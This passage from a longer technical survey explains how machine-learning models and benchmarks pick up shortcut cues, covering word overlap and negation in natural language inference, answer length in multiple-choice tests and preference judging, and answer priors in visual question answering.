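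Their retraining experiment supports this explanation. After they added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT scored 100% in all six columns. Part of this improvement came from learning the templates. When they left out the entailed passives but kept the non-entailed ones, BERT got every entailed passive wrong, apparently because it had learned that passives never entail. The added pairs also raised accuracy on non-entailed items in another researcher's comparisons, from 28% to 73% for short comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog") but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

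### Necessary and sufficient cues

HANS shows that overlap is not enough to establish entailment, but that doesn't mean a model should ignore overlap. Joshi and colleagues separate these two claims using two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the chance that removing or replacing a cue would change the label. The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the chance that adding the cue to an example without it would produce the label.

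Let *X* be the cue, *C* the rest of the input and *Y* the label. Let *Y*(*X* = *x*) be the label that the example would have if we set the cue to *x*. Then for a cue *x*, a label *y* and a context *c*,

PN = *P*(*Y*(*X* ≠ *x*) ≠ *y* | *X* = *x*, *C* = *c*, *Y* = *y*)

PS = *P*(*Y*(*X* = *x*) = *y* | *X* ≠ *x*, *C* = *c*, *Y* ≠ *y*).

Joshi and colleagues imagine replacing a word with another drawn at random from those that fit the context. Averaging over contexts gives one PN and one PS for each cue and label.

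They apply this to the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor."

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The actor paid the doctor. | Entailment |
| The **teacher** paid the doctor. | Neutral |
| The actor **liked** the doctor. | Neutral |
| The actor paid the **guard**. | Neutral |
| **An** actor paid the doctor. | Entailment |

The original hypothesis overlaps heavily with the premise. Replacing one of its words at random reduces the overlap and usually changes the label, because the new word is seldom a synonym. Overlap therefore has a high probability of necessity (PN) for entailment. Its probability of sufficiency (PS) is lower, because "The doctor paid the actor" uses the same words as the original hypothesis but doesn't follow from the premise.

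To estimate PN, Joshi and colleagues took a random sample of 20 examples, had a language model fill in replacement words, and labeled the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for punctuation. These values are rough because the sample is so small, but the gap between punctuation and the other two is wide.

These probabilities give four kinds of cue. Joshi and colleagues illustrate high sufficiency with the example of adding "the movie is brilliant" to a review. Whether that sentence is also necessary depends on what else the review contains.

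| | Low PS | High PS |
|---|---|---|
| **Low PN** | A director's name; punctuation | A sentence of praise in a review already full of praise |
| **High PN** | Negation; word overlap | The only sentence of praise in an otherwise neutral review |

Joshi and colleagues define a cue's spuriousness as 1 − PS and call the cue spurious if this is above zero. They admit that this definition may be too strict, because some context can change the effect of almost any word, which would make every cue spurious. In practice, they would accept a cue with a high PS. But all four cues in the left-hand column are spurious by either standard, so PN is needed to distinguish "not" from a director's name.

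PS also gives an odd result in Eisenstein's toy grammar of restaurant reviews. A positive review with a plain verb always has a favorable adjective, as in "was delicious", so changing "was" to "wasn't" always makes it negative. The PS of "wasn't" for a negative review is therefore 1, and by this measure the word is not spurious at all. Yet if reviewers use negation equally often in praise and in criticism, half of the reviews containing "wasn't" are positive. PS doesn't reflect this because it is calculated only from reviews that don't already have the label, which excludes "was disappointing", a review that "wasn't" would make positive. In inference, adding "not" to an entailed hypothesis usually produces a contradiction, while adding it to a neutral one usually doesn't, so the PS of "not" may be moderate rather than low. Even so, a reader needs the rest of the sentence to know what "not"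 does to the label.

It is also difficult to choose what should replace the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava, who call both cues logically independent of the inference, removed each cue in a way that kept the correct label. "The performer compensated the physician" shares only the word "the" with the premise about the doctor but still follows from it. "The differential will stay the same" contradicts a premise about a growing differential, as "The differential will not grow" does, but without using "not". With replacements like these, the PN of both cues would be zero by design.

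The two teams are measuring different things, and both are partly right. No inference requires a particular word, because a paraphrase can express the same meaning. But in a given sentence, "not" may be the only word that conveys the negation, and a model that ignores it will misread the sentence.

### Testing, balancing and erasing

Changing a name and checking that the prediction stays the same doesn't work as a test for "not", because adding or removing "not" should often change the prediction. The alternative is to keep the cue and change the rest of the example, as HANS does by including examples of full word overlap with each label. But the new examples may be hard for reasons unrelated to the cue.

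Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with pairs from MNLI in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. They trained both models on MNLI, and published these accuracies in 2022:

| Model | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | High-overlap MNLI, entailed | High-overlap MNLI, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

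RoBERTa-large seems to rely heavily on overlap on HANS but hardly at all on MNLI. Joshi and colleagues point out that the non-entailed HANS pairs depend on passives and on adverbs such as "probably", which are rare in this role in MNLI, so some of the HANS errors may come from unfamiliar grammar. However, the 93.6% may overstate the model's ability, because about half of the MNLI exceptions that McCoy and colleagues counted have a negation only in the premise, and a model can get those right by using negation as another shortcut.

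The distinction also matters for developers who try to remove a cue's influence. Joshi and colleagues compared word overlap with an irrelevant cue, two exclamation marks that they had added to some MNLI hypotheses. They balanced the labels within each group of examples, then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. Accuracy was about the same with and without the exclamation marks. But a model trained only on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training data.

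High-overlap and low-overlap examples require different knowledge. A high-overlap example may require only the fact that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap example may require the fact that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. Balancing the labels doesn't supply this knowledge, so a developer needs more examples of the rare kind or a model that already encodes it.

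Another approach is to erase the cue from a model's internal representation. Joshi and colleagues did this by repeatedly training a linear classifier to detect the cue there and removing the direction the classifier used. Erasing the exclamation marks had no significant effect on accuracy. After about 300 rounds, the method had largely erased overlap, but accuracy had fallen sharply on high-overlap pairs that aren't entailments, the pairs that erasure was supposed to help. To recognize that "The doctor paid the actor" reverses the roles in the premise, a model needs information about whether the same people appear in both sentences.

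For the same reason, finding a cue inside a model doesn't prove that balancing failed. A model has to represent the "not" to interpret "not good" correctly. A linear classifier could detect overlap with 90.5% accuracy in an ordinarily trained model and 91.5% in one trained on balanced data. By contrast, balancing made the exclamation marks much harder to extract, although two other debiasing methods left them almost as easy to extract.

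BERT's errors on HANS therefore come from treating word overlap, a necessary cue, as a sufficient one. The model needs other evidence besides the shared words. Making a model ignore the overlap would cause a different mistake, because the model would treat a necessary cue as irrelevant.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models do much better on HANS, but not perfectly. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without training it on the task, and it scored 82%. Their version of BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 52% and answered "entailment" for about 95% of the pairs.

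They also tried giving GPT-4o a formal representation of each sentence's meaning. The model then answered "no" more often on both datasets, which raised its HANS score to 87% but lowered its MNLI score from 91% to 75%. The representations exaggerated small differences in wording. A model can thus score higher on HANS by answering "no" more often, so the scores for the two labels should be reported separately.

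Reasoning before answering helps a lot on sentences with complicated structure. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested Claude on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. At the sixth level of complexity, without reasoning, Claude answered 80.9% of the easy questions correctly when the sentence was plausible and 43.0% when it was implausible. This suggests it was often guessing who did what from the words alone. Reasoning raised these scores by 13.7 and 48.9 points, which almost closed the gap. On the hard questions, Claude still got only about 60% right.

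Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed every noun from pairs of sentences and measured how much of their advantage over guessing eight language models kept, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. Qwen, for example, kept 63% on MNLI, where its accuracy fell from 88.9% to about 68%. The seven models that answered without reasoning kept 36–70% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though the team tested it on fewer examples.

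The models might have memorized MNLI, so the team made 368 new pairs based on Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. When the team removed nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. When the team instead removed function words, which include many of the cues, the models kept more of their performance on the pairs that avoided those cues. Memorization can't explain this, because no model had seen the pairs.

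The experiment shows that these models can use the cues, but not that they misuse them. When half of a sentence is missing, a "not" in the hypothesis is good evidence of a contradiction, so it is sensible to use it. A model that treated it as sufficient would answer "contradiction" even when the full sentences show otherwise. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that success on damaged MNLI pairs is more informative about the benchmark than about the model.

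Shared wording still distorts how models represent meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that reused most of its words but meant something different. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 often represented the original as closer to the misleading sentence than to the paraphrase. Models trained specifically to represent meaning separated the sentences almost perfectly when a named entity had changed, but struggled when only an attribute or a relation had changed, such as who did what to whom. Many HANS pairs also differ in who did what to whom.

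Recent models often fail to account for negation, the opposite of the mistake that worried researchers in 2018. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent open and closed models gave the same answer with and without the negation in 37–71% of cases. For instance, a model may answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. The study used questions rather than inference pairs, so its figures don't show how often the models would misjudge a contradiction.

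The models register the negation to some extent. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that open-weight models complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", but the negation typically weakens their preference for this wrong answer. Disabling some of the models' attention modules, which pass information between words, largely restored the right preference. The researchers conclude that these modules act as a shortcut from "animal" and "fly" to "bird" and outweigh the part of the model that processes "cannot". A developer who trained such a model to give "not" less weight, because negation seemed a spurious cue, would make this error worse.

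## Answer length in multiple-choice tests and preference judgments

Students who don't know the answer to a multiple-choice question can improve their odds by picking the longest option. Exam writers qualify the correct option so that nobody can dispute it, but they can leave wrong options short because nobody complains if those are too simple. A question about antibiotics might offer "They cure colds", "They kill viruses", "They prevent fevers" and "They kill or slow the growth of many bacteria, though some strains are resistant". Both experienced writers and beginners make this mistake, according to *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*.

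Choosing the longest option is a form of *test-wiseness*. Millman, Bishop and Ebel defined the term in 1965 as "a subject's capacity to utilize the characteristics and formats of the test", or of the test-taking situation, to get a high score (quoted in *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness*). Testing specialists usually treat it as a source of construct-irrelevant variance. A test-wise person can outscore a naive one who is equal in the ability being tested (ITB Academic Tests, *What is test wiseness?*).

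Answer length is a legitimate cue in a test of test-wiseness. *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes one in which four of the 24 questions on each form test whether students can use the length of the correct option to identify it. Thirty-nine new medical students averaged about 65% on the whole test.

The advantage students get when the correct option is the longest may be small in ordinary exams. *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* reports an average score of 66.2% on questions with this flaw and 61.9% on questions without it. The p-value was 0.047, which would not be statistically significant after correction for the ten flaws tested, and the two sets of questions may also have differed in difficulty.

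### Answering without the question

Researchers can look for such cues in a benchmark by showing a model only the options, without the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four language models this way on three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a description of an everyday situation continues). Each prompt began with a few solved examples that also lacked questions. With four options, guessing is right about 25% of the time.

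The models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama 2 70B had the largest gain, 33 percentage points, on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the correct answers.

The researchers tested three explanations, one of which was that the models had memorized the answers. They showed the models each question with four copies of the correct option, with four blanks, or with no options at all, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models almost never beat the baseline. This makes memorized letters an unlikely explanation, but a model that remembered the wording of the correct option would also fail this test.

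Another explanation was that some options look correct by themselves. The researchers had the models judge each option separately as true or false. If a model accepted *k* options, including the correct one, it scored 1/*k*. It scored 0 if it accepted only wrong options and 1/4 if it accepted none. On ARC and MMLU, models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they were probably comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better when they judged each ending separately, as expected if the style of each ending was the main cue.

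The third explanation was that models infer the missing question. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this was about as accurate as answering from the options directly. In 43 of 50 ARC questions that Llama had answered correctly this way, one of the options answered the question Llama had written, and 42% of those 43 questions meant the same as the original. When Llama chose a wrong option, its question never matched the original. Some of the success therefore came from recovering the question, but much of it must have come from something else.

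Later models seem to work out the missing question more often. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models that can write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-5 got 55.7% of ARC questions right from the options alone. The team read 180 samples of three models' reasoning about ARC questions. When a model guessed the question and chose the correct option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option.

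The models also recalled relevant facts and eliminated false options. They sometimes used superficial cues, but these were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. One model, for example, chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Written reasoning may not show what determined an answer, but it did pass some checks. For example, when the researchers duplicated the correct option or made it false, the models always mentioned the change or switched their answer.

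### Whether inferring the question is a shortcut

If two of the options are that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that it isn't, anyone can guess the question. Choosing correctly still requires knowing the fact that the question was meant to test. A model that chooses correctly from the options alone has shown relevant knowledge, though not the ability to read a question.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the options from an ARC question without the question itself. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and the question asked which would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The model chose the engine, which is correct, but because it was the only option not found in a kitchen, which has nothing to do with heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose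 the bottle.

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction by counting a question as having a shortcut only if models choose the correct option without seeing the question and the question they infer doesn't match the real one. In TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% counted as having a shortcut. A language model judged whether the questions matched, and it agreed with a human annotator in 82% of validation cases.

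The other 94% of questions may still contain superficial cues. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reports that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. TruthfulQA's developers responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, then trained a simple classifier on six properties of these answers, including word count, number of negations and amount of hedging. It distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

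Length contributed little to this result, since accuracy was still 68.4% without the word count. It fell to 62.5% without the number of negations. As Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, "no" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception. Still, a weak model could use the word without knowing anything about the subject, while a strong model worked out the answer. The *BenchMarker* rule depends on how strong models appear to succeed, so it can miss cues that only weaker models rely on.

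The link between length and truth also varies between benchmarks. In HaluEval, where models must tell accurate answers from made-up ones, Namjoo and colleagues found that the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3, so the exam strategy of picking the longest answer would do very badly there.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) treats success from the options alone as a weakness of multiple-choice tests, even when the model infers the question. It proposes that models write their own answers, which another model compares with a reference answer. This is sensible if the test is meant to show that a model can produce an answer. But inferring a question and then answering it correctly is reasoning, and it often uses the knowledge the test was written to measure. Cues that work without that knowledge, such as the lone object from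 outside the kitchen or an unusually long option, are a harder problem for a multiple-choice benchmark.

### Length when the question is present

A cue that helps a model answer from the options alone may have no effect when the model is also given the question, as it normally is. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 questions to expose models that rely too much on the options. None of the 12 models they tested appeared to do so when given both the question and the options.

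Length can still affect answers in this situation. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, had GPT-4o lengthen options without adding anything that helped answer the question. For a question about France's capital, "Paris" might become "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". They then tested models on MMLU with either the correct option or one wrong option lengthened.

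| Model | Original options | Longer correct option | One longer wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4% | 94.1% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% |

The smallest model was the most easily influenced. Some of the gains in the third column may come from hints in the added words, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer before it rewrote the options. A manual check of 100 examples found a problem in only one. But such hints can't explain the losses in the last column, and GPT-4o's own loss was small.

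Length and content are harder to separate in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026), where models had to choose the description that fit a photograph of, for example, a bird. Short descriptions mentioned two or three visible features, and long ones mentioned more. When all four descriptions were short and omitted the species name, GPT-4o chose correctly 62.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 45.2% when only the correct description was short. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.5% in both cases.

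GPT-4o's result looks like a preference for length, since the longer wrong descriptions made more claims to check and should have been easier to reject. But a long description of a similar bird may also match more features of the photograph than a short, correct one. A model that counted only the matches would make the same errors without responding to length itself.

### More information or more words

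Developers also compare models by having a person or another model choose the better of two written responses. A model's *win rate* is the share of these comparisons it wins. Longer responses tend to win, but this doesn't prove the judge is biased, because giving more information takes more words.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two. They assume that the quality a judge sees in a response *z* to an instruction *x* has two parts:

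quality(*z* | *x*) ∝ desirability(*z* | *x*) + information mass(*z* | *x*).

*Desirability* covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the response, measured by its conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

The main experiments used GPT-4 as both writer and judge. A response pasted three times in a row was three times as long but contained no more information, and it lost to the original more than half the time. Responses filled with broad, unrelated details also lost. But when the researchers asked for detailed responses, these contained more information and beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

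GPT-4 was therefore not simply rewarding length. The experiment is less informative about subtle padding, because a response that repeats itself three times is easy to notice. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of useful information, since a surprising but irrelevant fact can increase it. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 preferred a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred a shorter one.

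Hu and colleagues propose reducing the effect of length by comparing each response with a reference response of similar length. Models trained on preference data tend to write longer responses. When the researchers applied the method to these models, the training still improved the win rate, but by less than in the ordinary comparison.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Another approach keeps the original responses and adjusts the win rate afterward. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what the win rate would be if the two models' responses had the same length. They estimate the probability that the judge prefers model *m* to baseline *b* on instruction *x* as

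logistic( θ(*m*) − θ(*b*) + φ · tanh(Δ/*s*) + [ψ(*m*) − ψ(*b*)] · γ(*x*) ).

The logistic function, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*t*)), turns any number *t* into a probability. The θ terms represent each model's general quality. Δ is the difference in length between the two responses, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers drop the middle term and average the result over all instructions.

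They tested the adjustment by asking models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline, a GPT-4 model from late 2023, won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary responses when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail. The adjustment narrowed this range to 41.9–51.6%. Some of the original difference may have been fair, since Hu and colleagues found that detailed responses contain more information.

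The adjustment also raised the correlation with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of responses, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (*p* = 0.07). Chatbot Arena did not yet adjust for length, so its rankings could still reflect any preference voters had for longer responses. The better match suggests that the GPT-4 judge gave length more weight than people did, but it does not suggest that people ignored length or were wrong to consider it.

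A developer can still exploit the adjusted score. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's responses to a few characters and left intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the model's losses to length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the win rate to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length of one model's responses could move its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

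### A wine stain and a boiling point

An invented example shows how the adjustment can remove too much. A user asks how to get red wine out of a wool sweater. The shorter response says to blot the stain and rinse it with cold water. The longer one also says to use a wool detergent, avoid bleach and dry the sweater flat. Another asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. The shorter response is "100 °C". The longer one gives the same answer after praising the question and remarking that people have boiled water for thousands of years.

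Suppose the difference in length is the same in both pairs. The judge's bias toward length adds 0.5 to the number inside the logistic function in favor of the longer response. The extra advice about the sweater rightly adds another 1.5.

| | Wine stain | Boiling point |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of length itself | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of extra useful content | 1.5 | 0 |
| Judge prefers the longer response | 88% | 62% |
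| Judge without the bias prefers the longer response | 82% | 50% |
| Regression's estimate for equal lengths | 50% | 50% |

The regression in the last row uses which model wrote each response and how long the response is, but not what it contains. Suppose the two kinds of question are equally common, and two models each write the longer response half the time for each kind. Neither model wins more often, so the regression attributes the longer responses' whole 75% win rate to length. When we set the difference in length to zero, it estimates a 50% win rate for both questions. This is correct for the boiling point, where the extra words are padding. For the wine stain, the estimate should be 82%, but the regression removes the effect of the useful advice along with the bias.

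We had the same problem with the enthusiastic reviewer, whose longer review really was more helpful. Dubois and colleagues recognize that comparing models as if their responses were the same length is a simplification.

The loss is usually smaller in practice. If one model gives better advice than another at every length, θ can reflect this and the adjusted score will keep it. A model is most likely to lose credit if it is better mainly because it gives longer answers to the questions that need them. To separate padding from content, researchers would have to vary one while holding the other fixed, as Hu and colleagues did by repeating a response.

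### Style control on leaderboards

Leaderboards based on human votes now commonly make a similar adjustment. LMSYS introduced it for its Chatbot Arena in *Does style matter?* (2024). The regression estimates each model's strength and includes terms for response length, headers, lists and bold text. It divides the difference in length by the total length of the two responses, so a response of 520 tokens (words or parts of words) counts as only slightly longer than one of 500, while one of 40 counts as much longer than one of 20.

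Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, and lists had the next largest, 0.031. With a length coefficient of 0.249, if two models are equally strong and the normalized difference in length is 1, the one with the longer response wins about 56% of votes. The adjustment moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that longer responses may also be better in substance, for example when they explain the steps of a solution, and that its analysis did not account for this. It planned randomized trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

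The adjusted ranking has been this leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a newer ranking that uses the same four style features. In the newer ranking's votes, the length coefficient was 0.169 in one stage and 0.394 in another. The 95% interval for the lower figure included zero, so the influence of length may depend on who is voting and which models they compare. *RSI Arena* also reports the unadjusted ratings, so readers can see how much the adjustment matters.

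Other leaderboards adjust for different features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* includes a response's loading time in its adjustment, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emojis and emotional tone. For code suggestions, *Copilot Arena* (2025) found that adjusting for length and speed barely changed which models were in the top and bottom groups. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French leaderboard, cautions that what remains after such an adjustment "should not be read as pure skill".

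A developer can reduce this uncertainty by stating the desired length in the instruction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many requests don't make clear how long the response should be, so judges have to decide for themselves. If the user asks for at most 50 words, a 200-word response fails to follow the instruction, however useful its content.

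## Answer priors in visual question answering and the dispute over VQA-CP

In visual question answering (VQA), a model gets an image and a question about it, such as "What color is the plate?" Often the question alone is enough for a good guess. An *answer prior* is how often each answer is correct for a type of question, before anyone consults the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, list some strong priors in the original VQA dataset, which has about 614,000 questions on 204,000 photographs:

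| Question begins with | Most common answer | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a clock | Yes | 98% |
| Do you see a | Yes | 87% |
| Is the man standing | No | 69% |
| What sport is | Tennis | 41% |
| How many | 2 | 39% |

Some answer priors come from how people wrote the questions. The writers could see the photograph, and people rarely ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless it does. Other priors come from the world, where most bananas are yellow. A network given only the questions scored 48.2%, while the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, which also used the images, scored 60.4%.

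### Two images for every question

To counter these priors, Goyal and colleagues balanced the answers to each question separately, because a model could still learn which kinds of question usually have the answer "yes" even if "yes" and "no" were equally common across the dataset. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph. In the resulting dataset, VQA v2, a model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both photographs in a pair, so it gets at least one wrong.

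For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable photograph. Sometimes the object was so small that the similar photographs didn't contain it. In other cases, a photograph with a different answer was hard to find because exceptions to the usual answer are rare. Few photographs show a banana that isn't yellow, and the collection may have none of a woman flying.

The 2016 winner scored 54.2% on the balanced data after training on the original data. Training on all of VQA v2, which is about twice as large as the original data, raised this to 59.1%. The question-only network still scored 43.0%. Balancing had weakened the priors but not removed them, and the remaining priors were the same in the training and test sets, so learning them still improved test scores.

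### VQA-CP

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, responded with datasets whose priors differ between training and testing. They called these datasets VQA-CP, for "changing priors", and most researchers use the version that rearranges VQA v2. The team sorted questions into 65 types by their first few words, then grouped them by type and correct answer. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white", but if the dog is black, the question about it belongs to another group.

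An algorithm then assigned each whole group to either training or testing. It was designed so that words in the test groups would also appear somewhere in the training groups, and models would not face unfamiliar concepts. Both sets contained the same kind of photographs.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that a model which looks at the image should recognize a black dog even if "white" was the most common color in training. The models of the time mostly failed this test:

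| Model | VQA v2, all questions | VQA-CP v2, all questions | VQA v2, yes/no | VQA-CP v2, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.1% | 8.8% | 64.4% | 19.4% |
| Question-only network | 43.0% | 16.0% | 68.0% | 35.1% |
| SAN | 52.0% | 25.0% | 68.9% | 38.4% |
| MCB, the 2016 winner | 59.7% | 36.3% | 77.9% | 41.0% |

The last column is the best evidence that the models relied on priors. If they had only failed to recognize what was in the images, they should have scored about 50% on yes/no questions. A score of 41% suggests that they were giving answers that were common in training but less often correct in the test set.

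The test is also harsher than it may seem. If all the "Is there a" questions answered "yes" go into training and all those answered "no" go into the test, the rules "always say yes" and "say yes if the object is there" fit the training examples of that type equally well, as with the code rule and the language rule for Spanish code and English prose. A model can then learn what "no" means only from other types of question.

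Agrawal and colleagues also built a model to resist the priors. One part recognizes objects and properties in the image without receiving the opening words of the question, and another predicts what kind of answer would make sense. The model scored 31.3% on VQA-CP v2, six points more than SAN, the model it was based on. On VQA v2 it scored 48.2%, about four points less than SAN.

### How to win without looking

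Other researchers soon reported scores above 50% on VQA-CP. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues (2020) found three problems with how those researchers had achieved their scores.

First, most methods relied on how Agrawal and colleagues had built VQA-CP. An answer that is common for a question type in training is usually rare in the test set, so the test priors are roughly the inverse of the training priors, and a method can score higher simply by avoiding common answers. Second, VQA-CP has no separate validation set, and many researchers chose their settings by checking scores on the test set. Third, researchers usually retrained a model on VQA v2 before checking that it still worked under ordinary conditions. VQA v2 has more balanced answers, so inverting the priors lowers accuracy less there.

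To show how much these practices could achieve, Teney and colleagues tried some methods that nobody would want to use. One takes the frequency of each answer in training for the question type, inverts these frequencies, and uses them to draw an answer at random. Its only input is the question type. Another trains an ordinary model and then excludes its top answer. A third adds copies of the questions with random images to the training data, and penalizes the model for giving the right answer to those copies.

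The last column of the table shows accuracy on 8,000 questions held out from VQA-CP's training set, which have the same priors as the training data.

| Method | VQA-CP test: yes/no | VQA-CP test: number | VQA-CP test: other | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% | 64.73% |
| Inverted random guessing | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 24.35% |
| Ordinary model, top answer forbidden | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% | 30.90% |
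| Random-image penalty, strong | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% | 54.24% |

Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. Forbidding the top answer nearly doubled yes/no accuracy, but it more than halved accuracy on the held-out questions. Part of the gain probably comes from checking the test set during training, because reversing the answers of a model that is right 43% of the time should yield little more than 57%. Teney and colleagues followed the common practice of reporting each method at the point in training where its test score was highest, and reversing works best on a model that has barely learned to use the image.

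Retraining can hide how much accuracy a method loses. The penalty with random images lowered accuracy on the held-out questions by about ten points, but when the team retrained on VQA v2 and tested there, as other researchers had done, accuracy fell by less than three points.

### Looking at the wrong part of the image

Some methods seemed to have a better explanation for their success. HINT, for example, uses maps of where people look when they answer a question to train the model to be most sensitive to the same regions. It raised accuracy on VQA-CP by about eight points, which its developers credited to better use of the image.

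In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this explanation by giving HINT the wrong maps. All three also helped write the critique by Teney and colleagues.

| Training | VQA-CP v2 test | VQA-CP v2 training set | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 40.1% | 84.0% | 64.4% |
| HINT, regions people looked at | 48.2% | 73.9% | 61.3% |
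| HINT, regions people ignored | 48.0% | 71.2% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random regions | 48.1% | 72.0% | 59.5% |
| Penalty for giving any answer, on 1% of the data | 48.9% | 78.0% | 62.6% |

The human maps were no better than random ones. A similar method, SCR, gave the same result. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that all these methods work by interfering with training, so the model learns the priors less well. In the last row, they did this directly by training the model to score every possible answer zero on a small part of the data, and they matched the gain without any maps.

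The human maps had some effect on which image regions the model relied on. But even with them, only about 30% of HINT's correct answers depended most on one of the three most relevant regions. A higher VQA-CP score therefore doesn't show that a model uses the image better.

### When a prior is evidence

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, take a milder view of the priors than the work discussed so far, which treats them as something to remove. They think "blue" is a reasonable first guess about the color of the sky, as long as the model changes its answer when the image shows a gray one. Their method penalizes a model if a second network can guess the answer from the model's representation of the question. If the penalty is too strong, the model may not even learn that "What color" questions call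 for the name of a color.

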